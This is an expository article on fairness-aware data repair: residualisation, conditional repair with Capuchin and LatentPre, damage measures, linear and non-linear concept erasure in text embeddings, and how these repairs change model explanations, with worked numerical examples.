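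Another safeguard is to limit how much a record may change. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a method by Calmon and colleagues that lets the user set such limits. In data on criminal defendants, a limit could prevent the program from giving ten prior convictions to someone who had none. The user has to specify the limits separately for each dataset.

### Yes/no fields that become fractions

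Residualisation preserves the differences between people in the same group but not the form of the data, as in the earlier example of the Medicare column. Fairlearn's hospital example uses its *Diabetes 130-Hospitals Dataset*, which describes 101,766 admissions of diabetic patients. Length of stay is a whole number of days from one to fourteen, and Medicare coverage is a yes/no field.

Suppose that a fifth of the patients are African American, that 35 per cent of them and 40 per cent of the others are on Medicare, and that they stay in hospital 0.1 days longer on average. Residualisation then makes these changes:

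| | African American patient | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicare (1) | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Not on Medicare (0) | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Three-day stay | 2.92 days | 3.02 days |

The changes are small, and a linear model can easily use the new numbers. But a program that looks for patients whose Medicare field equals 1 will find none, and rounding the fields back to 0 and 1 will restore the original correlation with race.

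Residualisation is a linear operation, so it preserves some relations exactly. If one column is the sum of two others, it still is after residualisation. Likewise, if age has been split into yes/no columns for three bands, a patient's entries still sum to 1, although none of them is a whole number. Quantile repair does not guarantee this, because it transforms each column with its own nonlinear function.

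### What residualisation does to a covariance

Covariance measures how far two features rise and fall together. Let x and y be two features and s the sensitive attribute. Residualisation replaces x with x* = x − w(s − s̄), where w = Cov(x, s) / Var(s), and treats y in the same way. Multiplying out the covariance of x* and y* gives four terms, and after two of them cancel,

Cov(x*, y*) = Cov(x, y) − Cov(x, s) × Cov(y, s) / Var(s).

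The features therefore lose exactly the part of their covariance that runs through the sensitive attribute. With two groups, that part equals

π₀π₁ × (gap in average x) × (gap in average y),

where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population. What remains is the average covariance within the groups.

Residualisation can change the correlations among the remaining features. If two features each correlate with the sensitive attribute at 0.5 and with each other at 0.25, it removes their correlation with each other completely. The changes are much smaller in the hospital records, so Fairlearn's statement that the correlations among the other columns stayed in place is nearly true there. If two features each correlate with race at 0.05, their shared correlation with race contributes only 0.0025 to their correlation with each other. The plots in Fairlearn's *CorrelationRemover visualization*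 round to two decimal places, so they would seldom show a change of that size.

Whether the covariance lost in removal reflected a real relation between the features depends on what produced it. Suppose two equally large groups average 14 and 12 years of education, and the more educated group earns $6,000 more on average. With income in thousands of dollars, the differences between the group averages contribute ¼ × 2 × 6 = 3 to the covariance between education and income.

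Suppose first that education has no effect on income and that employers pay the second group less. Education and income then have a covariance of 3, although neither influences the other. An analyst who ignored the groups would conclude that each year of education adds $600 to income. Residualisation correctly reduces the covariance to zero.

Now suppose that each year of education does add $3,000 to income, and that this accounts for the whole income gap. Residualisation again reduces the covariance from 15 to 12, but this time the 3 it removes also comes from education's effect on income. The regression slope is still $3,000 a year, because the variance of education shrinks in the same proportion. But if other causes give income a standard deviation of $6,000, the share of income variance that education explains falls from 56 to 50 per cent. Anyone who used the altered records to study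 inequality would underestimate the role of education.

The formula subtracts 3 in both cases, but comparing the relation within groups with the relation between them can help distinguish the two. The gap in income matches what the within-group relation predicts only in the second case. In a third case, the group with more education earns less, so the subtracted part is negative. Removal then strengthens the relation and may reveal one that the difference between the groups had hidden.

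### Measuring damage

A repair could make any feature perfectly fair by giving everyone the same value. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of raising every applicant to the maximum exam score. No cut-off could then separate the groups, or the qualified applicants from the unqualified. Evaluating a repair therefore requires measuring the damage it does as well as its fairness.

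Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution F and the repaired distribution F′:

D = Σ F(x) × log [ F(x) / F′(x) ].

The damage, D, is calculated separately for each combination of the sensitive attribute and one non-sensitive attribute, such as education, and the results are averaged. D is zero if the distributions are unchanged and grows as values that were common become rare. A feature that becomes constant has infinite damage because all its other values have disappeared.

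Langbridge and colleagues note that they have not yet calibrated the measure, so a damage of 0.4 is hard to interpret by itself. For comparison, shifting a bell curve by d standard deviations causes a damage of d²/2, so 0.4 corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations. In the worked example of experience and output, residualisation moved each group by two-thirds of a standard deviation, a damage of 0.22. The damage is the same whether the adjustment destroyed legitimate signal (case A) or corrected false records (case B).

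To measure fairness, they took people with the same non-sensitive attribute and divided the divergence between the groups' distributions after repair by the divergence before. The ratio is 0 after complete removal, 1 if nothing has improved and above 1 if the repair has increased the divergence. They compared three repairs in 500 simulations. Two were the geometric repair described earlier and the "distributional" repair from their *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024). The third was a new method that keeps collecting records from each subgroup until more would hardly change the estimated distribution. The table gives the logarithm of the ratio, so lower numbers still mean less remaining dependence.

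| Repair | Dependence left (log) | Damage | New records: dependence left (log) | New records: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | −8.4 | 0.394 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Distributional | −4.5 | 0.307 | −4.2 | 0.325 |
| New method | −13.6 | 0.399 | −5.4 | 0.431 |

The distributional repair did the least damage but left the most dependence. The new method removed far more dependence than geometric repair for practically the same damage, so removing more dependence doesn't always cause more damage. The new method had an advantage, though, because it learned from a sample with enough records from every subgroup, while the other methods used a sample of the same size in which some subgroups had few records.

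On the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and education as the non-sensitive one, geometric repair left 0.3 per cent of the original dependence in age, 22 per cent in capital gains and 311 per cent in capital losses. The repaired capital-losses column therefore depended more strongly on sex than the original. The new method left 0.4, 14 and 56 per cent, respectively. A likely reason for the increase under geometric repair is that most people in Adult have no capital losses. If averaging turns the zeros for men and women into slightly different numbers, those numbers identify a person's sex. Langbridge and colleagues do not report damage for these data.

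Their measure would miss much of the distortion described above. They ran their experiments on one feature at a time, so low figures for age and years of work would not rule out a record of a 25-year-old who started work at ten. The measure also compares distributions rather than individual people's values. Shuffling everyone's income within each subgroup would keep the damage at zero, because the distribution of income would not change, but it would destroy the relation between income and the other features within each subgroup.

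Applying the formula to all the features together would detect the shuffling, but it would still penalize impossible records only lightly. Suppose a tenth of the repaired records describe impossible people and the rest follow the original distribution. The damage is then log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, because the formula sums only over records that could occur in the original data. Swapping F and F′ in the formula would make the damage infinite. An analyst who cares about plausibility should therefore also count the repaired records that break known rules, such as a minimum working age.

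### Conditional repair

Conditional repair removes differences that amount to illegal discrimination but keeps those that a legitimate feature explains, a distinction that Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders drew. Langbridge and colleagues point out that it therefore has to change the data less.

The best-known illustration, which Salimi and colleagues also use, is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 it admitted 44.3 per cent of male applicants and 34.6 per cent of female applicants. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants, and within departments there was a slight bias in women's favour. If it is fair to judge applicants by the standards of the department they choose, most of the overall gap needs no repair.

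Equal overall rates can also hide discrimination. In an example from Salimi and colleagues, a college's department A admits 80 per cent of its male applicants and 20 per cent of its female ones, and department B does the reverse. Most applicants of each sex apply to the department that admits their sex at the lower rate, so the college admits 32 per cent of both men and women. Because these overall rates satisfy statistical parity, a repair aimed only at parity would not correct the discrimination within departments.

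Capuchin, a system built by Salimi and colleagues, requires the user to sort the features into admissible and inadmissible ones. A sensitive attribute is allowed to influence the outcome through admissible features, such as the choice of department, but not through inadmissible ones, such as hobbies. Capuchin then adds and deletes training records until, among people with the same admissible features, the outcome no longer depends on the sensitive attribute or on any inadmissible feature.

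A lending example shows the arithmetic. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and education is the only admissible feature.

| | Group A: approved | Group B: approved | Rate for both after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 480 of 600 (80%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 76% |
| Non-graduates | 200 of 400 (50%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 44% |
| Everyone | 68% | 52% | A: 63.2%, B: 56.8% |

The repair turns 48 recorded approvals in group A into refusals and 48 refusals in group B into approvals. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 6.4, and the remaining gap reflects the difference in education. If education were on the inadmissible list, everyone's rate would become 60 per cent and education would no longer help to predict approval.

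Nobody's age, income or education changes in this example. The table follows the simplest of Capuchin's algorithms, which keeps the joint distribution of all the features and alters only their relation to the outcome. This avoids the distortions that quantile repair and residualisation cause, but it rewrites outcomes. Capuchin's other algorithms are designed to change as few records as possible and preserve the features only approximately.

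Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Adult data with sex as the sensitive attribute. They treated marital status as inadmissible because Adult records household income for married people, and married men outnumber married women in the data. Occupation, education, age and working hours were admissible. To measure discrimination, they compared the odds of a favourable prediction for men and women who were alike on the admissible features. A partial repair removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1 per cent. Dropping sex and marital status had an effect on fairness similar to that of the repairs but lowered accuracy much more.

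They also compared Capuchin with the quantile repair of Feldman and colleagues. On a simplified version of COMPAS, quantile repair brought the races' overall rates closer together but increased the racial disparity among people with the same number of convictions and severity of charge, though the increase was not always statistically significant. The test was somewhat unfair to quantile repair because Salimi and colleagues applied it only to the training records, and its designers meant it for new records as well.

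### When the list of legitimate features is wrong

Conditional repair depends on which features are listed as admissible and which as inadmissible. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) examined what happens when a useful feature is on the wrong list or missing from the data. In one of their examples, a town depends on a single factory that is about to close. A lender can use an applicant's ZIP code to identify a risk that the applicant's present wealth does not show. But ZIP code also correlates with race, so a cautious lender may declare it inadmissible and lose that information.

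Their method, LatentPre, is designed to recover such information by adding an unrecorded feature to its model of the data. This latent feature takes one of a few values, affects both the outcome and the inadmissible features, and is independent of the sensitive attributes. LatentPre repeatedly estimates each person's probable value and updates the model to fit. It then generates new training data from the model and discards the latent feature.

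For the first test, Zheng and colleagues moved randomly chosen useful features to the inadmissible list: one in Adult, one in COMPAS and six in Census-KDD, a larger set of American census records. For the second, they deleted the same number of useful features. They trained random forests and neural networks on the repaired data, tested them on unaltered records, and measured discrimination much as Salimi and colleagues had. Compared with the original data, LatentPre achieved the following:

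| Dataset | Useful features wrongly inadmissible: discrimination / AUC | Useful features missing: discrimination / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | −80% / −0.2% | −75% / −0.4% |
| COMPAS | −46% / −0.5% | −50% / −0.3% |
| Census-KDD | −77% / −4.2% | −83% / −2.6% |

Most of the predictive information therefore remained even when the list of admissible features was wrong. On the Adult dataset, adding the latent feature to the repair raised a neural network's AUC by 14.7 per cent when a useful feature was wrongly listed as inadmissible, and by 3.7 per cent when that feature was missing. The gain is larger in the first case because the feature is still in the data, where the program can use it.

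Four earlier methods of conditional repair, including Capuchin and *CausalPre* (2025), preserved less accuracy. *CausalPre* learns the permissible relations from the data and tries to preserve their statistical character. One version of Capuchin always either increased discrimination or was less accurate than simply dropping the sensitive and inadmissible features. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to heavy distortion of the data. Salimi and colleagues had reported better results for Capuchin, their own system.

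LatentPre also deliberately distorts relations among features. To estimate the latent feature, it divides the relevant inadmissible features into two sets and removes the direct links between them. For example, it loses some accuracy about how ZIP code relates to related fields in order to preserve the relation between ZIP code and default. That may suit a lender who only wants to predict default, but it would serve a researcher studying neighbourhoods poorly.

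Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why fairness improved less on COMPAS. Useful and sensitive information are closely entangled in that dataset, and it has only 6,130 records, so a flexible model can pick up accidental patterns.

### Who decides what is legitimate

Critics can object that conditional repair lets discrimination back in through the features it treats as admissible. Salimi and colleagues treated the number of prior convictions in COMPAS as admissible, though they acknowledged that race may influence it. Conditional repair therefore preserves any difference in convictions that comes from uneven policing, and the repaired data still pass its test of fairness. Langbridge and colleagues likewise leave differences in education between white and non-white Americans in place, as "(regrettably)" not theirs to repair. A lender could deliberately keep a disparity by declaring the feature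 that carries it admissible.

Salimi and colleagues reply that only users can decide which features are admissible, so the decision is part of defining the problem. Even methods that don't ask for a list imply one, since full removal treats every feature as inadmissible and leaving the data alone treats every feature as admissible. A written list at least gives applicants and regulators something specific to dispute. The factory town shows that a strict list also has drawbacks, and these may harm the people the lender meant to protect. In the scholarship example of Zheng and colleagues, poor students' high test scores indicate unusual resilience, which a repair that blocks test scores would overlook.

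The reply is a good argument for having a list, but it does not show that any particular list is right. In the lending example, moving education from one list to the other changes the remaining gap from 6.4 points to zero, and the data give no reason to prefer either choice. An analyst can report the results under both. For a feature such as prior convictions, which reflects both behaviour and policing, it is better to check the measurement before putting the feature on either list.

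LatentPre makes its latent feature independent of race and sex by design, so the feature can recover only the part of a signal that is unrelated to them. If the groups differ in something that affects repayment and that a lender may properly consider, the method discards that difference unless an admissible feature records it.

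## Removing an attribute from text and image embeddings

Conditional repair requires a user to judge each feature, so the features must have meanings. A neural network can turn a text or an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other models can use as input, but the individual numbers usually have no meaning. BERT, a language model from Google, represents a text by 768 numbers. None of them records gender, but a classifier can often predict from all of them together whether a biography describes a man or a woman. Removing gender from embeddings is therefore like decorrelating a table with unnamed columns, any of which may be a proxy for gender.

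Researchers call this task concept erasure. Linear concept erasure projects the embeddings so that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved that a projection achieves this if and only if every number in the projected embedding has zero covariance with the attribute. For a yes/no attribute, this means both groups must have the same average embedding, as in a residualised table. Unlike residualisation, the methods below learn a correction from a labelled sample and can then edit new embeddings without group labels.

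### SAL, LEACE and SPLICE

When an attribute has two groups, its direction is the line between their average embeddings. Linear erasure moves every embedding along this direction onto a flat surface, so embeddings that differed only in this direction become identical. The three best-known recent methods all move embeddings along this direction, but each sets the surface at a different angle.

SAL (spectral attribute removal) places the surface at right angles to the attribute's direction. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) tilts it so that the embeddings move as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

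r(**x**) = **x** − W⁺QW(**x** − **x̄**),

where **x̄** is the average embedding. The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, Q picks out the part that lies along the attribute's direction after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLICE, which they later renamed SPLINCE. The method also needs labels for the task that the embeddings will serve. It tilts the surface onto which it projects the embeddings to include the task's direction, which leaves the covariance between embedding and task unchanged.

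In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. There are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and four-fifths of the nurses are women and four-fifths of the surgeons are men. The average woman is then at (1, 0.6) and the average man at (−1, −0.6), so the gender direction, from the average man to the average woman, also includes profession. The average nurse is at (0.6, 1) and the average surgeon at (−0.6, −1), so the profession direction is only 28 degrees from the gender direction.

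After erasure by any of the three methods, all that remains of an embedding (x₁, x₂) is the quantity x₂ − 0.6x₁, multiplied by constants that depend on the method. The second number, which used to record profession, changes as follows:

| | Share of people | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 1 | 1.18 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
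| Female surgeon | 10% | −1 | −1.18 | −1.60 | −2.50 |
| Male surgeon | 40% | −1 | −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.63 |
| Average nurse | | 1 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared distance moved (both numbers) | | 0 | 1.53 | 1.36 | 2.13 |

Women and men now both average zero, as the condition requires. SPLICE keeps the average nurse at 1 by moving male nurses to 2.5, and it changes the embeddings most. A linear classifier can still separate the professions because the example has no noise. In noisy data it would make more mistakes than before, because the 80 per cent of people in the typical combinations are now closer to the boundary relative to the noise. As with the residualised Medicare column, a non-linear model can still recover gender perfectly, because each of the four kinds of person has a different value.

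*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how the effect of removing an attribute depends on c, the cosine of the angle between the attribute's direction and the task's. Orthogonal projection, which SAL uses, leaves 1 − c² of the squared length of the task's direction. In the example, c is 0.88, so 22 per cent is left. A different projection can preserve the task's direction, but it must stretch some embeddings by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²), which is 2.1 in the example and about 7 when c is 0.99. When the two directions coincide, no linear edit can remove the attribute and keep the task's direction.

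LEACE was also tested on 30 small networks in the extreme case where two features used exactly opposite directions. It reduced detection of one feature to chance, but the mean squared error in reproducing the other rose from 0.020 to 0.044.

### Costs and benefits in text

When the directions overlap less, erasure may reduce accuracy only slightly. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. For each profession, they also measured the difference between the rates at which the classifier correctly recognised men and women. This gap, combined over all professions, shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1 per cent, but the gap widened to 0.158. The retrained classifier could still treat men and women differently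 because equal average embeddings do not guarantee equal rates of correct recognition.

Older methods often removed far more than necessary. Iterative nullspace projection trains a classifier to predict the attribute, removes the directions it used, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from BERT. Twenty rounds eliminated 360 dimensions but left some of the information, whereas LEACE removed all the linearly available information by eliminating 17 dimensions. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, called existing methods "overzealous" because they also removed desirable features.

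The choice between SAL and LEACE can also matter a great deal. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, and measured how well it still predicted text. Its loss was 0.69 bits per byte before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. SAL left the model worse than guessing from word frequencies alone, which gives a loss of 2.90. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. Some of the damage was unavoidable, because a model needs grammar to predict words, but the extra damage from SAL was not necessary to erase the part-of-speech information.

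Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on samples of biographies and toxic comments with different correlations between the task and the attribute, then tested them on data without that correlation. Classifiers that use the attribute as a shortcut do worse on such a test, so removing the attribute can raise accuracy as well as lower it. SAL and LEACE removed more task information as the correlation grew. When the task label and the attribute coincided in 90 per cent of cases, LEACE kept 7 per cent of the squared covariance between embedding and task, and SAL kept 0.1 per cent. But on the biographies with all 28 professions, removing gender barely reduced accuracy, because it removes only one direction, which holds little of the information that distinguishes the professions.

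There is less evidence on images. Holstege and colleagues ran their image test on raw pixels instead of embeddings. The algebra is the same for both, but the overlap between the attribute and the task has to be measured in each case.

Erasing an attribute improves embeddings when the attribute is irrelevant to the task and interferes with it. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied LEACE to embeddings of Swiss court case summaries in German, French and Italian. The goal was to match summaries of the same case across languages, but the embeddings also grouped documents by language. Erasing language helped searches find the matching summary more often in every test except one, where results were already perfect, and some small models overtook larger ones. As in case B of the worked example, the removed difference was unrelated to the quantity of interest.

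### Why retraining makes the projections equal

SAL, LEACE and SPLICE are projections that remove the same directions. Holstege and colleagues proved in their second theorem that a linear model makes identical predictions after any of these projections if it is retrained each time without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Such a model is therefore no more accurate with SPLICE than with LEACE, even though SPLICE preserves more covariance with the task.

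The reason is visible in the sliding picture. Every embedding travels along a line parallel to the attribute's direction, and each surface crosses that line once. The landing point identifies the line but not where on the line the embedding started, whichever surface the method uses. In symbols, a model with weights **w** on the projected embedding P**x** computes

**w** · (P**x**) = (Pᵀ**w**) · **x**,

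which is a weighted sum of the original numbers. The sums it can compute this way are exactly those that ignore movement along the removed directions. All three projections allow the same sums, so training selects the same best one.

In the example, suppose a model trained on LEACE's output gives the second number a weight of 1. A model using that number alone would need a weight of 1.36 after SAL and 0.64 after SPLICE to make the same predictions. A better projection can therefore rescale the remaining linear signal but cannot recover what the removal destroyed. The scale matters if training penalises large weights, because a stronger signal needs less weight. It also matters if nobody retrains the model that reads the embeddings, as when someone edits the embeddings inside a trained language model.

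### Stereotypes and facts in Llama

Holstege and colleagues made edits of this second kind in Llama models. They wanted to remove occupational stereotypes, such as the association of nurses with women, while keeping factual gender, such as the fact that a queen is a woman. A regression estimated how strongly each influenced the model's choice of gender. The results are odds ratios, so 1 means no influence. For Llama 2 7B, they were:

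| | Weight on stereotypes | Weight on factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | about 0.8 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | about 0.8 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | about 0.8 | 24.27 |

All three methods removed the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SAL also removed much of the factual knowledge. SPLICE lost none of it but distorted the weight on factual gender, multiplying its odds ratio by 1.54. LEACE multiplied the odds ratio by 0.77, a smaller change. To keep the model's treatment of factual gender close to the original, LEACE is therefore the better choice here, although SPLICE is designed to protect that information.

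The overshoot probably comes from the stretching that moved male nurses from 1 to 2.5 in the example. SPLICE preserves the embeddings' covariance with factual gender, but it makes some individual embeddings more extreme, and the network's later layers respond to the individual embeddings. Holstege and colleagues found even larger overshoots in further tests across the model's layers.

### Non-linear erasure

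Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several earlier methods, including some meant to stop non-linear classifiers. Even after the best of these was applied to unmodified BERT embeddings, such classifiers could still recover gender or race with accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above guessing. Their method, Obliviator, reshapes the embeddings in many small steps to minimise a measure of dependence that, like the one Sohn and colleagues used, is zero only under full independence. Obliviator reduced the classifiers' accuracy to roughly the level of guessing.

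Obliviator reduced task accuracy less when it had access to the task labels, and less on embeddings from newer models. With task labels on DeepSeek's embeddings, fully erasing gender reduced accuracy on professions only mildly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model has entangled gender with profession, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world.

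They also made samples of tweets in which up to 80 per cent of the happy ones were in African American English and the same share of the sad ones were in Standard American English. Erasing race, which was inferred from dialect, reduced accuracy more as the imbalance grew. They attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence. But a skewed sample also strengthens the correlation between race and sentiment, which would make the loss of accuracy larger even if the estimates were exact.

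Part of the apparent loss of accuracy came from the erasure method. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress an embedding into a code and another to rebuild the embedding from the code and the person's gender. A penalty discourages any dependence between code and gender. Because the second network is given gender, the code doesn't need to include it, but must include everything else needed to rebuild the embedding. On BERT embeddings of biographies, classifiers could then predict gender with about 56 per cent accuracy, close to chance, and profession with about 74 per cent. At the same level of erasure, accuracy for profession with Obliviator was only 61 per cent when it used task labels and 56 per cent when it didn't.

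Simai and colleagues simulated data from three hidden quantities and made the attribute depend on only one of them. As they strengthened this dependence, erasure still removed the attribute completely, and the other two quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable. The quantity the attribute depended on gradually became harder to recover.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what any method can keep. If the edited embedding Z reveals nothing about the attribute A, then the information it retains about the original embedding X satisfies

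I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where H(X | A) is the information left in X for someone who already knows A. The limit sounds generous. An embedding that fully reveals a yes/no attribute with equal groups has to give up just one bit. But that bit may be the one a task needs. The clinic's blood measurement described earlier had four equally common levels, or two bits. The repair kept one bit, the most that this limit allows, and still made the measurement useless for predicting health.

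Experiments can't prove that erasure is complete, because they test only some of the possible classifiers. The guarantee of Simai and colleagues requires reconstruction and independence to be perfect, which training may not achieve. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes the general problem as largely open and warns that non-linear edits may damage unrelated information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear classifier destroys useful information unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

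### What carries over to tables

The zero-covariance condition, the geometry of overlapping directions and the equal-predictions theorem apply to any table of numbers. An analyst could use LEACE on a bank's records without asking new applicants for their sex or race. SAL is less suitable because its result, unlike LEACE's, depends on the units, such as whether the table lists income in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

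However, both methods mix the columns, so each edited column can contain a little of all the others. This does not matter for embeddings, because people don't interpret their individual numbers. But an "income" column that contains some age and some postcode is much harder to explain to an applicant or a regulator.

Losing a dimension also matters more in a table than in an embedding. For a yes/no attribute, LEACE removes one of BERT's 768 dimensions, but it would remove one of six from the Florida defendants' records. Experience was the only feature in the worked example, so LEACE would have to give every applicant the average of 8 years, and explained variance in case A would fall from 76 per cent to zero. Residualisation kept it at 53 per cent because it used each applicant's group, which let it preserve the differences within groups.

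*Oracle LEACE*, a version of LEACE from the research organisation EleutherAI, uses the true label of every item it edits, such as a person's group. It changes the data less than standard LEACE, but EleutherAI warns that it can increase the information available to non-linear models and advises against training deep networks on the result. The smallest edit that uses these labels is ordinary residualisation, so the warning applies equally to tabular data. The warning is consistent with the finding that TabPFN could identify almost everyone's sex after CorrelationRemover had run.

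## How explanations change

An explanation of a prediction usually lists the features that raised or lowered it and by how much. Altering the features can affect this list in three ways. A feature may no longer mean what its name suggests, its weight in the model may change, and the person who receives the explanation may be unable to check it or act on it. One of these can happen without the others. Residualisation, for instance, can change what a feature means while leaving its weight unchanged.

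### Weights in a linear regression

He and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to understand how features affect a model's prediction. Their strongest argument that residualisation preserves it is the equality mentioned earlier: in a linear regression, residualised features have the same weights as the original features in a model that also includes the sensitive attribute. Their proof uses matrices, but for one feature x and one attribute s the reasoning is short:

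1. The residualised feature is x* = x − w(s − s̄). Any formula a + bx + cs can therefore be rewritten as a constant plus bx* + (c + bw)s, in which x* has the weight b that x had before.
2. Because x* is uncorrelated with s, its best weight is the same whether or not the formula includes s.
3. Dropping s therefore leaves b unchanged.

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls the same result the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, after the economists who published it in 1933 and 1963. The book suggests reading b as the effect of one variable on the outcome while the others stay constant.

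The equality holds only when the comparison is with a model that includes the sensitive attribute, and many lenders' models leave it out. Compared with a model that omits the attribute, the weights can change a good deal, and in two of the examples the change made the explanation more accurate. In case B of the worked example, where the records of experience were wrong, residualisation raised the weight of a year of experience from 1.4 units of output to the correct 2. In the example where education had no effect on income and employers underpaid one group, it lowered the apparent value of a year of education from $600 to zero.

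He and colleagues note that the equality fails for partial repair. Removing half of the two-year gap in education would lower education's apparent value only from $600 to about $350. If the variance between the groups were more than twice the variance within them, removing half the gap would increase the misleading figure.

The proof also does not cover logistic regression, whose weights describe how a feature multiplies the odds of an outcome. He and colleagues found similar weights in their tests, but the weights should not be expected to match exactly. Suppose a certificate is equally common in two groups of equal size. It raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent in one group and from 10 to 50 per cent in the other, so it multiplies the odds by nine in each. For everyone together, it raises the chance from 30 to 70 per cent, which multiplies the odds by only 5.4. Residualisation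 would not change the certificate column, but the column's weight would still depend on whether the model includes the group.

### Similarity to the original features

The average correlations of 0.993 to 0.994 that He and colleagues report between original and altered features follow from a simple formula. Let r be a feature's correlation with the sensitive attribute. Residualisation removes a share r² of the feature's variance. The removed part is uncorrelated with the rest, so the covariance between the original and the residualised feature equals the variance of the residualised one. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

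correlation with the original = √(1 − r²).

A value of 0.993 corresponds to an r of about 0.12. The averages therefore mainly show that most columns in these datasets were only weakly correlated with the attribute before adjustment. In the worked example, experience is a stronger proxy, with r² = 4/13 and r about 0.55, and its correlation with its adjusted version is 0.83.

The more columns a dataset has, the more a few of them can change without much effect on the average. The COMPAS data have nine features, so an average of 0.994 means that none of them can have a correlation with race above about a third. The Adult data have 103 unprotected columns, so three could fall to 0.83 without pulling the average below 0.994, provided the others hardly changed.

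### What an adjusted value means

Suppose the employer in case A tells applicants that each year of experience adds two units to their predicted output. This is true of both the original and the adjusted model. In the adjusted model, however, "experience" is measured relative to the average of the applicant's own group, so a value of 8 means 10 recorded years in the first group and 6 in the second.

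SHAP values show the consequence for an individual. To calculate them, a program adds the features to a prediction in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. For a linear model, the usual version reduces to the feature's weight times the distance between the person's value and the average value. The table applies this to two applicants who are each average for their group. Their SHAP values, in units of output, are:

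| | First group, 10 years | Second group, 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Experience: +4 | Experience: −4 |
| Adjusted model, in adjusted features | Adjusted experience: 0 | Adjusted experience: 0 |
| Adjusted model, in original features | Experience: +4, group: −4 | Experience: −4, group: +4 |

The last two rows describe the same predictions. An explanation in original features has to list the group as a separate contribution, while one in adjusted features leaves it out. For the two applicants with 8 recorded years, adjusted experience would count as −4 for one and +4 for the other, although their application forms are identical.

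The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the term "correlation laundering" for cases in which proxies absorb the importance that belongs to a protected attribute, so that neutral-looking scores hide discrimination. An adjusted column can have the same effect, because the group's contribution is attributed to "experience". This hides discrimination in case A, where the hidden 4 units are an unjustified penalty or bonus, but not in case B, where they correct false records.

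Bian's benchmark contains a real example of a reassuring score. After residualisation, switching people's recorded sex in the Adult data left the model's predictions unchanged to four decimal places, but the parity gap stayed at about 18 percentage points.

An analyst therefore has to choose which features to use when explaining a model. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) warns that an explanation may be less faithful if it uses features other than the model's actual inputs. It also describes how a developer could abuse this choice by folding race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". When the data are residualised and the model is linear, an explanation can be translated exactly into the original features, so it loses no fidelity. The disadvantage is that the translated explanation shows a contribution from race or sex.

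### Giving the attribute its own weight

Removal can also help an analyst see how much a sensitive attribute contributes. In a model with many proxies, the attribute's influence is spread across them. Boedi and Grabner (2021), in *Learning to Ignore*, first train a neural network to give men and women with the same outcome similar internal features. They then combine these features into one number, add gender back as a second input, and retrain the last step. Since the combined number should be independent of gender, they read the weights on the two inputs as separate influences.

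On the Adult data, the weight for gender was about 4 and the weight for the learned number about 1. Adding gender back raised accuracy from 81 to 83 per cent and widened the parity gap from 5 to 15 percentage points, close to the 16 or 17 points of an ordinary network. Gender clearly carried information the model could use, but the 4 to 1 ratio is weaker evidence of this, because multiplying the learned number by ten would divide its weight by ten without changing any prediction.

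A large weight for gender does not establish discrimination either. In case A, people with the same experience produce the same output, so a regression on original experience and group gives the group a weight of zero. A regression on adjusted experience and group gives experience the same weight as before but attributes the entire gap of 8 units to the group, because the adjustment assigns to the attribute whatever it and the feature jointly explain. The second regression is useful for measuring the whole difference between groups, but not for measuring how much of it remains among people with equal qualifications.

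### Features that become important by leaking the attribute

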